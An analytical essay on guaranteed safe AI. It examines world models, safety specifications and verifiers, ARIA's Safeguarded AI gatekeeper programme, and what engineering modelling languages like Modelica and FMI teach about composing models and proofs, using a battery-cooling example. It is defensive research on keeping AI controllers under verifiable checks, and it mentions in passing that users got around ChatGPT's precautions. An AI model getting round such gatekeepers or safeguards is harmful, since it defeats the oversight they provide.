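# Lessons from engineering modelling languages for world models in guaranteed safe AI

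## Safety proofs for AI and the world models they rest on

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for AI systems whose safety rests on a mathematical argument that a program can check. Before such a system acts, the argument must show that its actions will keep the probability of harm below a stated limit. This requires a description of the system's surroundings, called a world model. A world model consists of equations or program code that give what could happen next for each action the system might take. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and defined the family in their position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

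Dalrymple and colleagues start from the weakness of testing. Tests can reveal failures, but passing them doesn't show how a system will handle the next input. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of release. In the paper's simplest example, a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and one may infer that it "probably" fails less than once per million miles. Even that is generous, since a car that failed exactly once per million miles on average would complete a million miles without failure more than a third of the time. The inference also doesn't hold if human drivers start behaving differently around such cars. Dalrymple and colleagues would rather follow civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought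 the rate under 0.4% per decade.

Engineers have long used world models, though they seldom call them that. They assemble models of cars, aircraft and industrial robots from reusable parts, in languages such as Modelica, and simulate the machines before anyone builds them. The successes and failures of those models bear on how much trust a safety proof for an AI system deserves.

### World model, specification and verifier

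A battery pack with a cooling system will serve as an example. An AI controller sets the charging current, and the danger is heat. A very simple world model has one equation:

C · dT/dt = I²R − k(T − T_c)

T is the pack's temperature, C its heat capacity, I the current and R the electrical resistance, so I²R is the heat that the current produces. The last term is the heat that the coolant removes, where T_c is the coolant's temperature and k measures how well it removes heat. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, here that the pack never gets hotter than 60 °C. The verifier is the program that establishes whether the controller meets the specification in this model.

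In the formal definition of Dalrymple and colleagues, the AI system is a policy, a rule that turns past observations and actions into a probability distribution over the next action. The world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. A specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a permissible range. For a specification that caps the probability of harm, the claim comes to this:

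for every starting state s in S₀: P(harm | s, π, m) ≤ p

S₀ is the set of starting states the designers allow, π is the policy, m is the world model and p is the ceiling. The value of p cannot be derived mathematically, and Dalrymple and colleagues want it to encode society's risk criteria, ideally through collective deliberation.

A temperature limit is easy to write down, but "harm" in general is much harder to define. The paper suggests that an event causes harm if its outcome is worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better one. It calls this a starting point and admits that working it out in a complex world model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly". A simpler stand-in for harm may track actual harm in ordinary conditions but stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it.

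The paper also ranks verifiers, from Level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ad hoc tests rank near the bottom. Strong guarantees begin at Level 8, where a verifier that runs for a finite time can bound how much it has left uncovered. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. Such a result can come with a certificate, which is evidence that a small, simple program can check even if it was hard to find. A few hundred lines of code can be enough for the checker. A powerful, untrusted AI system can therefore search for the certificate, because people can check the result without trusting the system.

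### One run and all runs

Suppose, for illustration, that the current is 200 A, the resistance is 0.05 Ω, the coolant is at 25 °C, and the coolant removes 100 W for each degree of temperature difference. In a simulated charge, the temperature rises and levels off at 45 °C, well inside the limit. This simulation covers only one starting state and one set of values.

If the resistance can be anything up to 0.08 Ω, because cells age, and the coolant can be anywhere between 15 and 35 °C, then in the worst case the same current drives the pack towards 67 °C. The first simulation contained no mistake, but the engineer could have run many more like it without testing high resistance and warm coolant together.

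With the current capped at 175 A, the pack's safety can be proved without simulation. At 60 °C, with the oldest cells and the warmest coolant, the current produces 2,450 W of heat and the coolant removes 2,500 W, so the temperature falls. A pack that starts at or below 60 °C therefore never crosses the limit, however the resistance and the coolant temperature vary within their ranges. This proof covers infinitely many runs, and checking it only requires comparing two numbers. Control theorists call this kind of evidence a barrier certificate. The proof also covers any controller that never requests more than 175 A, including a neural network that nobody understands, so the paper leaves open how developers produce the AI system.

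*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a British research programme, draws the same contrast for language models. An evaluation asks the model a finite list of questions and estimates how often the answers are unsafe. Dalrymple wants a bound that holds for every member of an infinite family of plausible starting conditions.

### Chance and ignorance

Designers are uncertain about the battery in two ways. If a manufacturer's records show that one pump in a thousand fails in its first year, the designers face Bayesian uncertainty, which has known probabilities, and the verifier can use that figure in its calculation. The temperature of the coolant depends on the weather and on where the owner parks, and the designers know only that it lies between 15 and 35 °C. This is Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which the designers have a set of possibilities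 but no probabilities over it.

A bound that protects every owner has to hold at each coolant temperature separately. Suppose we instead filled in the missing probabilities by treating every temperature in the range as equally likely. An aged pack on a long charge at 200 A overheats whenever the coolant is above 28 °C, so the calculation would give a 35% chance of overheating. For an owner whose garage is always hotter than that, the chance is 100%. Dalrymple points out that some spaces of possibilities have no probability measure, so one cannot leave out the second kind of uncertainty by turning it into the first.

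The two kinds combine, which is why the formal definition has the world model return a set of distributions. If a pump fails during a charge with probability 0.001 in cool weather and up to 0.004 in hot weather, the model includes every value in between, and the verifier has to use 0.004. Dalrymple and colleagues propose treating people the same way. An accurate and readable model of human behaviour is probably out of reach, but a model can list the behaviours each person might show, and the verifier then has to establish safety for all of them.

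### From the model to the real battery

So far the claim is only about the model, m. It also holds for the battery in the car if two conditions are met, which the proof does not establish. The real starting state must be in S₀, and for every state and action that can come up, the model's set of distributions must include the one the real system follows. The real battery is then one of the cases the verifier has covered, so its probability of harm is at most the worst case in the model, which is at most p. A model that meets these conditions is called an over-approximation, because it allows every behaviour the real system can show, and usually more.

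The condition applies only to what is relevant to the specification, so the model can omit the colour of the casing or get it wrong, but its cooling coefficient must be right. If a filter clogs and the coolant removes 90 W per degree instead of the modelled 100, then at 60 °C it removes only 2,250 W of the 2,450 W of heat, and the pack exceeds the limit. The proof is still correct for the modelled battery, but it does not apply to the real one.

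Widening the model makes it more likely to include the real battery, but designers can then prove less. If the model allowed any coolant temperature up to 60 °C, it would certainly include the real battery. In the worst case, though, the coolant would remove no heat from a battery at its temperature limit, so no charging current would be provably safe.

Under the third criterion in the paper's definition of guaranteed safe AI, the world model should include all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, "if feasible", conservatively over-approximate them. Where over-approximation is not feasible, a system can meet the definition with a model that is merely good, and the number in the guarantee then has an error that nobody has bounded. A footnote in the paper partly addresses this problem. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably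 meets its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step per second and ε at one in a million, the bound is about 92% for a day and practically zero for a year. Using the bound also requires knowing ε, and therefore how wrong the model is.

Standard vocabulary makes it somewhat easy to overlook whether the world model is true. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, uses "verification" for checking whether a system meets its specification and "validation" for checking whether the specification and system meet people's needs. A guaranteed safe system can pass both checks and still fail because its world model is false. Whether a model is true of the world is a third question, and simulation engineers spend much of their time on it.

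### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of getting a world model by how much safety each would give if it succeeded:

- Level 0: no world model. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the design of the AI system.
- Level 1: a trained simulator that works as a black box.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system that generates probabilistic causal models (models of what causes what, with probabilities). People test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have written.
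- Level 3: one or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps with machine learning behind them, that human experts have audited in full.
- Level 4: models of real phenomena with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws.
- Level 5: again no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

Level 5's place at the top makes sense for claims such as "this program returns its list in sorted order", whose proof needs no facts about the program's surroundings. Few claims about physical harm can be proved that way.

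"Sound abstraction" at Level 4 is a precise form of over-approximation. Suppose a rule translates the states of a detailed system into states of a coarser model. The coarser model is a sound abstraction if, whenever the detailed system takes a step, the translated result is among the outcomes the coarser model allows from the translated starting state. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to predict whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that no one can deduce from physical law. The model would also need data about the initial state.

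Different parts of a single system may sit at different levels, with strict models for the sensors and looser ones for the people around them. The paper places models that engineers write by hand, as they do for aircraft controllers, at "Level 4 or 5". This seems too high for most of them. A battery model in an engineering library comes with equations and perhaps a comparison with measurements, but very rarely with a proof that it is a sound abstraction. Going by the paper's wording, Level 3 fits such models better, and only if experts have actually audited them.

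A sceptic may reply that the world is too complex for any adequate model. Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers. First, a model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less certain model gives a weaker guarantee. Second, an AI system that is dangerous because it can reliably carry out elaborate plans would show that accurate prediction is possible. Third, every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The second answer is the weakest, and I think it has an outright gap. A network may predict very well without anyone being able to write out what it has learned or bound its errors, and a model that auditors cannot read is Level 1. The third answer is right, but it doesn't help anyone decide how much to trust a particular number.

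### Modelica, SysML and the Functional Mock-up Interface

Modelica is a language for describing how physical systems behave. According to the Modelica Association's *Modelica Specification 3.7*, it supports the "acausal" connection of reusable components governed by equations. Acausal means that a resistor model, for example, relates voltage to current without fixing which is the input. Software later works out how to solve the combined equations of all the components. Otter, one of the language's designers, and colleagues describe it as suited to large systems that mix mechanical, electrical and hydraulic parts with controls, such as cars, aircraft and industrial robots. The first version appeared in 1997, and industrial use began in 2000. By 2019 the free standard library had grown to 1,300 models and 1,200 functions, according to the Modelica Association's *jubilee symposium 2019 Modelica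 History Session with Pictures* (2019). An engineer would model the battery pack by connecting models of a cell, a pump, a pipe and a heat exchanger.

SysML, the Systems Modeling Language, describes the plan of a system more than its physics. According to the Object Management Group (OMG), the standards body behind it, a SysML model can represent requirements, structure and behaviour, along with the analysis and verification cases that engineers use to check them. The current specification is version 2.0 (OMG, 2025). For the battery, a SysML model would hold the 60 °C requirement, the part responsible for meeting it and the test meant to confirm it. *OMG Adopts Systems Modeling Language* (Taft, 2006) reported the first adoption in July 2006. OMG had worked with the International Council on Systems Engineering to develop SysML as an extension of the software-design language UML. Version 2.0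 is built on a new core language, KerML, which is meant to give it a firmer foundation in syntax and meaning. The main users are systems engineers on large projects. OMG began certifying practitioners in the new version in June 2026 (OMG, 2026).

The Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI) is a standard for passing finished models from one simulation program to another. The exporting program packs a model into a single file containing executable code and a machine-readable list of the model's variables, and another program loads the file and runs it alongside its own models. MODELISAR, a European project, released the first version in 2010. The carmaker Daimler coordinated the project's work on the standard, which the Modelica Association now maintains. The car industry remains a main user because, for example, a battery supplier can give a carmaker a working model without revealing the equations.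 Modelica and FMI are often used together. *The OpenModelica Integrated Environment for Modeling, Simulation, and Model-Based Development* describes an open-source tool that is built on both and can run several FMI models side by side.

### ARIA's programme and its verdict on Modelica

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is probably the largest public attempt to build tools for such proofs that draws on this framework. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of the paper on guaranteed safe AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the budget at £59m. The original plan centred on a "gatekeeper", a safeguard that lets an AI system act only if its certificate passes verification. For the battery, the simplest gatekeeper is a program that blocks any current above 175 A. Advanced AI models would help experts write the world model and the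 specification, search for the proofs, and train a controller that is easy to verify. A simpler backup controller would take over if verification failed. The goals were a demonstration in a field such as balancing the electricity grid and, beyond that, a scientific consensus that AI with quantitative guarantees was a workable path.

The plan changed in November 2025, when the agency dropped the part that was to train specialised AI models, reasoning that general models were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the needed abilities. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) gives Dalrymple's account. The £18m set aside for that training went to tools. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. The programme is due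 to finish at the end of 2027 and has two technical areas. Tooling covers the theory, the software infrastructure, how people and AI work on models together, and the social side of who sets the specifications. Applications uses the tools, first in cybersecurity.

Researchers in the theory strand are looking for a common foundation in which people can express and combine many kinds of model, with both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024), on a two-day workshop in March of that year, considers existing engineering languages such as Modelica and DTDL, a Microsoft language for describing "digital twins" (running models of particular real objects). It finds such schemes "not adequate to express or version-control probabilistic models of real-world systems", and even less able to express proofs that a neural controller meets a probabilistic specification.

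The verdict is one sentence of background, with no argument or worked example, and it comes from a funder about to pay for an alternative. Its main points still look right. Modelica's standard library has had noise components since 2016, but a simulation with noise produces one random history at a time, and a verifier needs the whole distribution of possible histories, or a set of such distributions. The language also has no way to represent a proof. The complaint about version control is harder to judge. Engineers already keep Modelica files under ordinary version control, but the programme wants software that merges two people's changes according to what the model means and can identify the constraint that a conflict violates.

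But the verdict covers only what the languages can express, not what people have learned from using them. Dalrymple's original list of modelling languages to unify runs from differential equations to Petri nets (diagrams of events and the conditions that trigger them) and diffusion models, but includes no engineering modelling language. Yet the programme's possible applications include power grids, car electronics and aircraft flight dynamics, where engineers have been joining component models and comparing the results with real machines for decades. A new language with probabilities and proofs will still have to join parts, define what the equations mean, rely on some software to compute with them, and cope with whatever the modeller left out. Engineers have experience with these problems, including failures.

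## Three ways of joining component models, and what each preserves

A model of a whole car combines models of its components. A supplier might model the battery and another firm the cooling system, and an engineer at the carmaker then joins the two models. A safety proof about the car is a proof about the joined model, so it matters which properties of the component models carry over to it. In the two established methods, the components either share equations or run as separate programs that exchange numbers at intervals. ARIA is paying mathematicians to develop a third, more general method that would join the proofs along with the models.

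### Shared equations

Consider a smaller battery pack than before, cooled by air. Its heat capacity is 50 kJ/K, so it takes 50,000 joules to warm it by one degree, and its resistance is 0.05 Ω. A cooling path conducts 25 W to the air for each degree of temperature difference, and the air is at 25 °C. In Modelica, an engineer would use three component models, each with its own equations:

- Pack: C · dT_p/dt = I²R + Q_p
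- Cooling path: Q_a = G · (T_a − T_b) and Q_a + Q_b = 0
- Air: T_air = 25

Each Q is a heat flow, positive when heat enters the component. Under the path's second equation, the heat that enters at one end leaves at the other.

Components meet at connectors. A connector for heat has two variables, a temperature and a heat flow, as Coic explains in *What's inside a connector?* The engineer draws one line from the pack to the path and another from the path to the air. Modelica's *Connectors and Connections*, a chapter of the language specification, gives the rule for turning such lines into equations. Potentials, such as temperature or voltage, are equal at connected points, and flows, such as heat or current, sum to zero:

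T_p = T_a and Q_p + Q_a = 0

T_b = T_air and Q_b + Q_air = 0

Substituting these into the component equations gives Q_p = −G · (T_p − T_air), and the pack's equation becomes

C · dT/dt = I²R − G · (T − T_air)

At 100 A the current produces 500 W of heat. The path carries away 500 W when the pack is 20 degrees warmer than the air, so the pack settles at 45 °C.

Nobody wrote that last equation, and the author of the pack model didn't need to know how anyone would cool the pack. If the engineer connects a second identical cooling path to the same point, the flow equation becomes Q_p + Q_a + Q_a2 = 0 and the pack settles at 35 °C, with no change to the pack model.

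The rule also preserves conservation laws. Whatever heat leaves one component at a connection enters another, so if every component conserves energy, the joined model does too, however many components it has. The specification also requires connected variables to stand for the same physical quantity if both components declare one. A tool (the software that translates a model into a program and computes its behaviour) will therefore reject a connection between variables declared as a temperature and a voltage.

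Modelica does not treat a missing line as an error, however. It sets the flow at the unconnected point to zero. If the engineer forgets to connect the pack to its cooling path, the model is still legal, but it describes a perfectly insulated pack that warms by 36 degrees an hour. Someone will probably notice that, and the mistake is on the safe side because the modelled pack is hotter than the real one. A missing line between the pack and a hot charger beside it would be harder to notice and would make the modelled pack cooler than the real one, and a verifier would accept either model.

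### Counting equations

A tool can simulate a model only if the model has as many equations as unknowns. The battery model has eight unknowns because each of its four connectors has a temperature and a heat flow. The components supply four equations and the connections supply the other four.

Before Modelica 3.0, a tool could reliably check this balance only for a complete model. *Balanced Models in Modelica 3.0 for Increased Model Quality*, a March 2008 conference paper by Olsson, Otter and colleagues, describes the trouble this caused. In one of its examples, an author writes a component with the equations x + y = 0 and x = 3, and another author uses it and sets y = 2 + time. Each part looks reasonable, but together they have three equations for two unknowns, and a tool can't tell which author should change something.

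Version 3.0 requires every component to be balanced by itself. Leaving aside inputs, the number of equations in a component must equal its number of unknowns minus the number of flow variables in its connectors. The pack has two unknowns and one flow variable, so it needs one equation. The cooling path has four unknowns and two flow variables, so it needs two.

The rule works only if connectors have the right form, and Olsson and colleagues derive that form by counting. Let N components meet at one point, through connectors with n_f flows and n_p potentials each. The connection produces n_f sums and (N − 1) · n_p equalities. If each component needs n_e equations from outside, then

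N · n_e = n_f + (N − 1) · n_p

This must hold for every N, because a component's author can't know how many others it will be connected to. Setting N = 1 gives n_e = n_f, and setting N = 2 then gives n_p = n_f. Connectors must therefore have equal numbers of flows and potentials, and if they do, the equation holds for all N. A library's author can check each component once, and the count will still balance however users connect the components, as long as the language permits the connections. Proofs about AI systems need theorems like this, in which checking each part establishes a property of the whole.

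Having as many equations as unknowns doesn't ensure that a solution exists. Olsson and colleagues give the example of an ideal voltage source with a short circuit as its load. The same problem arises in the battery model if an engineer directly connects two air components, one at 25 °C and the other at 15 °C. There are four unknowns and four equations, but the equations require 25 to equal 15. If both were at 25 °C, there would be infinitely many solutions, because any flow of heat between them would satisfy the equations. Deciding whether a system of nonlinear equations has a solution is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every large case. Olsson and colleagues judged that rules strict enough to ensure a solution would make the language impractical.

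A contradiction in the model is mostly a nuisance in simulation, because the tool stops with an error message, but it is more dangerous in a proof. A safety claim covers every behaviour the model allows, and a contradictory model allows none, so every safety claim about it is true, including the claim that a battery with no cooling never overheats. A verifier that works with joined equations therefore also has to show that the model allows at least one behaviour from each permitted starting state.

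### Stable parts, unstable whole

Conservation survives joining, but stability does not. A system is stable if it returns to rest after a disturbance. Let x and y be the distances of two components from their resting values, and let a prime mark a rate of change:

x′ = −x + 2y

y′ = −y + 2x

If y stays at zero, x shrinks as e^(−t), and y does the same if x stays at zero. Each component therefore passes any stability test its own developers run. But once the components are connected, the sum s = x + y obeys s′ = −s + 2s = s, so it grows as e^t. Any disturbance in which x and y don't exactly cancel grows without limit.

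Control engineers test for this with the small-gain condition. If y stays at 1, x settles at 2, so the first component has a gain of 2, and so does the second. A disturbance that goes once around the loop comes back multiplied by 4. If the product of the gains is below 1, disturbances die out and the joined system is stable. The test is exact for this pair of equations, even with any positive numbers a and b in place of the two 2s, because the solutions are combinations of e^((−1+√(ab))t) and e^((−1−√(ab))t), which both shrink over time exactly when ab is below 1.

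A system can fail the test and still be stable. If the second equation is changed to y′ = −y − 2x, both gains still have size 2. The rate of change of x² is then −2x² + 4xy, and that of y² is −2y² − 4xy. The cross terms cancel when the two are added, so x² + y² always shrinks.

The cancellation has a physical counterpart. Engineers call a component passive if it can store energy, pass it on or turn it into heat but can't give out more than it has taken in. Springs, masses, resistors and capacitors are passive. At an electrical connection the voltages are equal and the currents sum to zero, so the power one component gives out equals the power the others receive. Connecting any number of passive components therefore can't increase the total stored energy. Many engineering models consist largely of such parts, which is probably one reason people can assemble them from libraries so easily.

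A controller usually isn't passive, because it has its own power supply and can respond to a small signal with a large action. The AI system in a guaranteed safe design is a controller, so the exception covers the physical parts around it but not the AI system itself. The designers need a bound on the AI system's gain or some other limit on what it does.

Modelica's rules do not test for any of this, which was not unusual among frameworks for building simulations from components. Mahmood (2013), in *A Verification Framework for Component Based Modeling and Simulation*, observed that most of them had weak or no built-in support for checking a joined model against its requirements.

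### Sealed units

Component models can be joined through shared equations only if suppliers hand the equations over. Many won't, because the equations and parameters of a battery cell can embody years of measurement that a competitor could use. They send a sealed unit instead, such as an FMI file. In co-simulation, each unit has its own solver and advances by itself for a short interval. A coordinating program then passes each unit's outputs to the others before the next interval begins. During an interval, each unit uses the values it last received from its neighbours, which may be out of date.

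A simple circuit illustrates what can go wrong. One unit is a 10 V source with an internal resistance of 2 Ω. It receives a current i and returns the voltage 10 − 2i. The other unit is a 1 Ω load, which receives a voltage v and returns a current equal to v. Solving both equations together gives 3.33 V. If the units exchange values instead, starting from 0 V, the voltages are

0, 10, −10, 30, −50, ...

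Each exchange doubles the error and reverses its sign. Because the circuit responds instantly, the doubling doesn't depend on the interval between exchanges, so shorter intervals only make the error grow faster.

The small-gain test explains the failure. The source has a gain of 2 volts per ampere and the load a gain of 1 ampere per volt, so the product is 2. With a load of 4 Ω the product is one half, and the voltages are 0, 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and so on, approaching the correct 6.67 V. The original circuit also converges if the units swap roles, so that the source receives a voltage and returns a current. The voltages are then 0, 5, 2.5, 3.75 and so on, approaching 3.33 V. Convergence therefore depends on the ratio of the resistances and on which unit computes the voltage and which the current, and someone who buys two sealed units may not know either of these.

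The exchange doesn't conserve energy either. In the first interval the source computes as if no current flowed, so by its own equations it delivers no power. The load then draws 10 A at 10 V, which is 100 W that no component supplied.

Engineers can remedy this by having the coordinating program repeat an interval until the units agree, moving only part of the way towards each new value. In this circuit, mixing two thirds of the old voltage with one third of the new one gives 3.33 V at once. But the right fraction depends on the two resistances, which are hidden inside the sealed units. The program has to estimate the fraction, so the units must be able to repeat an interval or report how their outputs respond to their inputs. The FMI standard makes both abilities optional.

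So a buyer can often get a good simulation from sealed units, apart from any error each unit's own solver adds. A proof is harder to get, because a verifier can run a sealed unit but has no equations to reason about, and each run covers only one history of inputs. Even if the supplier derived the physics carefully, the verifier is in the same position as with a learned black box, which Dalrymple and colleagues put at Level 1 of their ranking. The proof would also have to cover the coordinating program, since the −50 V above came from the exchange and has no counterpart in the circuit.

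### Contracts in place of equations

The supplier could publish an assume-guarantee contract with the sealed unit, stating that the component's outputs will stay within certain limits as long as its inputs meet certain conditions. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) traces the method to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli, who introduced it in the 1980s to check programs one part at a time.

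For the air-cooled battery, the supplier's contract might guarantee that a pack which starts at or below 60 °C never exceeds that temperature, assuming that the air never exceeds 35 °C and the current never exceeds 110 A. The supplier can prove this from its own equations, because at 60 °C the current produces at most 605 W of heat and the cooling path removes at least 625 W. The firm that makes the charging controller guarantees that the current never exceeds 110 A, assuming that the temperature reading never exceeds 60 °C, perhaps because it never tested the software above that.

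The carmaker now has two things to check. The pack's guarantee must imply the controller's assumption, and the controller's guarantee, together with the assumption about the air, must imply the pack's assumption. Both conditions hold, so the joined system is safe as long as the air stays below 35 °C. Neither firm has seen the other's equations.

The argument may appear circular, since each guarantee relies on the other. Time removes the circularity. In the version that Capucci and Myers start from, a component has a state s, an input i and an output, and its developer proves two statements:

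safe(s) and assumption(i) ⇒ safe(next state)

safe(s) ⇒ guarantee(output)

If both components start in a safe state, each one's present state is enough to guarantee its present output. That output supports the other component's assumption, which keeps the other component safe at the next step, and the argument repeats from there. This works only if outputs depend on the stored state and do not respond instantly to inputs. The voltage source and its load respond instantly, so two contracts that rely on each other would prove nothing about them.

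Contracts lose information that the equations contain. Suppose the car will be sold in a country where the air reaches 40 °C, and the carmaker limits the current to 90 A. According to the equations, the pack would settle at about 56 °C. But the contract covers air only up to 35 °C, and the carmaker doesn't have the equations needed to work out a new one. Suppliers must guess which conditions their customers will need, and a cautious supplier will promise little.

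The carmaker must also have some reason to believe the contract. An auditor could inspect the supplier's proof in confidence. Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which Ammann lists among the techniques that ARIA's programme might draw on. It convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a supplier could use one to show that its secret equations satisfy the contract. Ammann cautions that adapting such work to the scale of the problem needs more research, and that the recipient must have good reason to think the proof is about the system in question. Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof would be about the supplier's model and not the cells in the car, and outsiders would be less likely to spot an error in secret equations than in public ones.

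### ARIA's common substrate

A real system rarely fits one modelling language. The battery obeys differential equations, the charging software moves between discrete states, pump failures follow a probability distribution, and the controller may be a neural network. ARIA's theory teams are therefore looking for a common foundation, which Ammann calls a "substrate". She argues that choosing one existing language would limit from the start which systems the programme could handle. She compares the most ambitious version of this goal to the relational model for databases, which Edgar Codd proposed in 1970 and which became the basis of the query language SQL.

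The programme is betting on category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things compose. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, where two arrows that meet end to end combine into one. A double category has two kinds of arrow between its objects. In *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025), the objects are interfaces, such as the battery's heat connector. Arrows of the first kind are wirings, which join systems with given interfaces into a larger system. Arrows of the second kind relate one interface to another so that systems can be compared, for example by matching a detailed model with a coarse one.

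Suppose one battery model has a temperature for each of 96 cells and another has a single temperature for the whole pack. An engineer could replace the detailed model with the coarse one and then connect the cooling model, or connect the cooling model first and simplify afterwards. The laws of a double category state when both orders give the same result. If they do, engineers can simplify a part without re-examining the whole system.

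Capucci and Myers extend this from models to proofs. They noticed that an assume-guarantee contract has nearly the same form as a component. A component has one function that updates the state and another that produces the output, and a contract has an implication about each. A component with a proved contract can therefore be treated as a slightly different kind of component, whose states, inputs and outputs carry conditions, and the operation that joins components also joins their contracts.

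Two rules follow. First, if every component has a proved contract, and the guarantees imply the assumptions along the wiring, as in the carmaker's check above, the joined system has a proved contract. Second, if a coarse model has a proved contract and faithfully simulates a detailed one, the detailed model has the corresponding contract. The second rule resembles over-approximation, since a proof about the simpler model carries over to the more complex one. Both rules hold for ordinary state machines, for state machines with probabilities or several possible next states, and, with changes, for differential equations.

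### Joining proofs of stability

For differential equations, Capucci and Myers treat stability, which joining failed to preserve above. The standard evidence for stability is a Lyapunov function, a number computed from the state that is zero at rest, positive elsewhere, and falls as the system runs, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. It is a good certificate because it can be checked without solving the equations.

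A component with inputs needs a looser version, since a neighbour may keep disturbing it. In the unstable pair, x² can serve as the function for the first component. Its rate of change is −2x² + 4xy, which is at most 4y² − x². This bound is a contract that uses quantities instead of yes-or-no conditions. If the input y stays small, x becomes small too. Likewise, the rate of change of y² is at most 4x² − y².

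Adding the two certificates shows that the rate of change of x² + y² is at most 3(x² + y²). This bound permits growth, so it does not prove stability, and the pair does in fact grow. If both couplings are ½ instead of 2, the same steps give a rate of at most −¾(x² + y²), which proves that the joined system is stable.

Capucci and Myers prove that this procedure works in general. Their certificates include an extra term, the "slack", which accounts for what the components feed back to one another, and the slacks add up as wirings are combined. The joined certificate always exists in their framework, but it proves stability only if the total slack is smaller than the rate at which the functions fall, which the engineer has to check each time.

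The condition can fail for a stable system when the functions are badly scaled. With couplings of 2 and ¼, the product of the gains is ½, so the pair is stable. The plain sum x² + y² doesn't prove this, because the bound on its rate of change contains the term +3y². The weighted sum x² + 8y² does, because its rate of change is at most −½x² − 4y². The theory shows how to combine well-chosen certificates, but it doesn't supply the functions or the weights. In ARIA's plan, AI systems would search for them.

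The result is narrower than the programme's ambition in two other ways. First, stability doesn't fit the general construction that Capucci and Myers use for yes-or-no contracts, so they had to build a separate one that follows the same overall pattern. This suggests that a single substrate may contain many special cases. Second, their components exchange inputs and outputs. Modelica allows connectors of that kind, but its physical connectors, such as the battery's heat connectors, carry only potentials and flows, with no fixed direction. To include the battery, an engineer would first have to choose a direction, for instance by making the pack output its temperature and receive heat. Libkind and Myers describe systems that join by sharing variables, but the 2026 certificates don't cover them.

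The paper's worked example of two stable systems in a row also contains a mistake. The formula should require the first system's output to satisfy the second system's assumption, but it uses the first system's assumption instead. The argument is easy to repair, and the theorems don't depend on it. Still, a proof-checking program would have rejected the formula, and so far Capucci and Myers have presented the mathematics only on paper. They leave practical implementations to future work, along with properties of whole histories, such as "the pack always cools down again eventually".

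### What exists so far

The mathematics has led to working software for building models, but less for proving things about them. *Compositional Modeling with Stock and Flow Diagrams* (Baez, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents StockFlow, a package for epidemiology. Its diagrams have boxes for groups of people, such as the susceptible and the infected, and arrows for the rates at which people move between them. Earlier programs for such diagrams treated each model in isolation, so modellers combined two by passing data files or by building a third model by hand. StockFlow joins diagrams at the boxes they share. It also keeps each diagram separate from its mathematical meaning, so the same diagram could be read as differential equations or as something else. The paper demonstrates StockFlow on a simplified version of a COVID-19 model used in Canada.

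That is a practical use of the theory on a real type of model. In 2022, though, StockFlow implemented only the joining half of a double category, with no support for comparing open diagrams and no safety contracts. Baez and colleagues remark that one of the main challenges for applied category theory is to produce useful software that its intended users embrace.

ARIA's output is at an earlier stage. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams are meant to produce a single "dissertation-length definition" of the languages, from which other teams will build world models, specifications and certificates. The page lists the projects led by Myers and by Capucci as active. It lists the "core representation" project, led by Ohad Kammar at the University of Edinburgh, as closed, which may only mean that the work is finished.

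CatColab, a collaborative modelling program from the Topos Institute that Ammann includes in her reading list, is probably the closest thing to a general tool. It treats every model as a categorical structure. *Set-theoretic models of double theories*, a draft CatColab design note, says that not every model in science or engineering can usefully take that form. Its examples of poor fits are stock-flow diagrams with arbitrary flow functions and systems of general differential equations, and most Modelica models are of the second kind. The note proposes adding a simpler kind of model, built from ordinary sets, to accommodate such cases.

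## Whether a model has one exact meaning

Theorems about joining models assume that each model has a definite meaning. But a model is text or a diagram, and a verifier can prove something about it only after someone has specified which behaviours it allows. Most engineering modelling languages specify this only partly, yet engineers have used them successfully.

### From a text to a set of behaviours

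A formal semantics is a mathematical rule that assigns each model a set of behaviours. Grönniger, Ringert and Rumpe (2014), in *System Model-Based Definition of Modeling Language Semantics*, write the rule as

Sem: L → P(S)

L contains every model that the language's syntax permits. S is the semantic domain, a set of well-understood mathematical objects, and P(S) contains all the subsets of S. For the battery, S could be the set of all conceivable temperature histories. If the model m is the equation C · dT/dt = I²R − k(T − T_c) with its numbers filled in, Sem(m) is the set of histories that satisfy it, one for each starting temperature. The claim that the pack never gets hotter than 60 °C then means that Sem(m) lies inside the set of histories that stay at or below 60 °C.

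A model can have a very large Sem(m) without being vague. If the modeller writes only that the resistance lies between 0.05 and 0.08 Ω, the set contains histories for every resistance in that range, and a proof has to cover all of them. Grönniger and colleagues want languages to support such underspecified models, because designs are incomplete during most of development. A model is vague when two competent readers assign different sets to the same text, so that a proof under one reading may not hold under the other.

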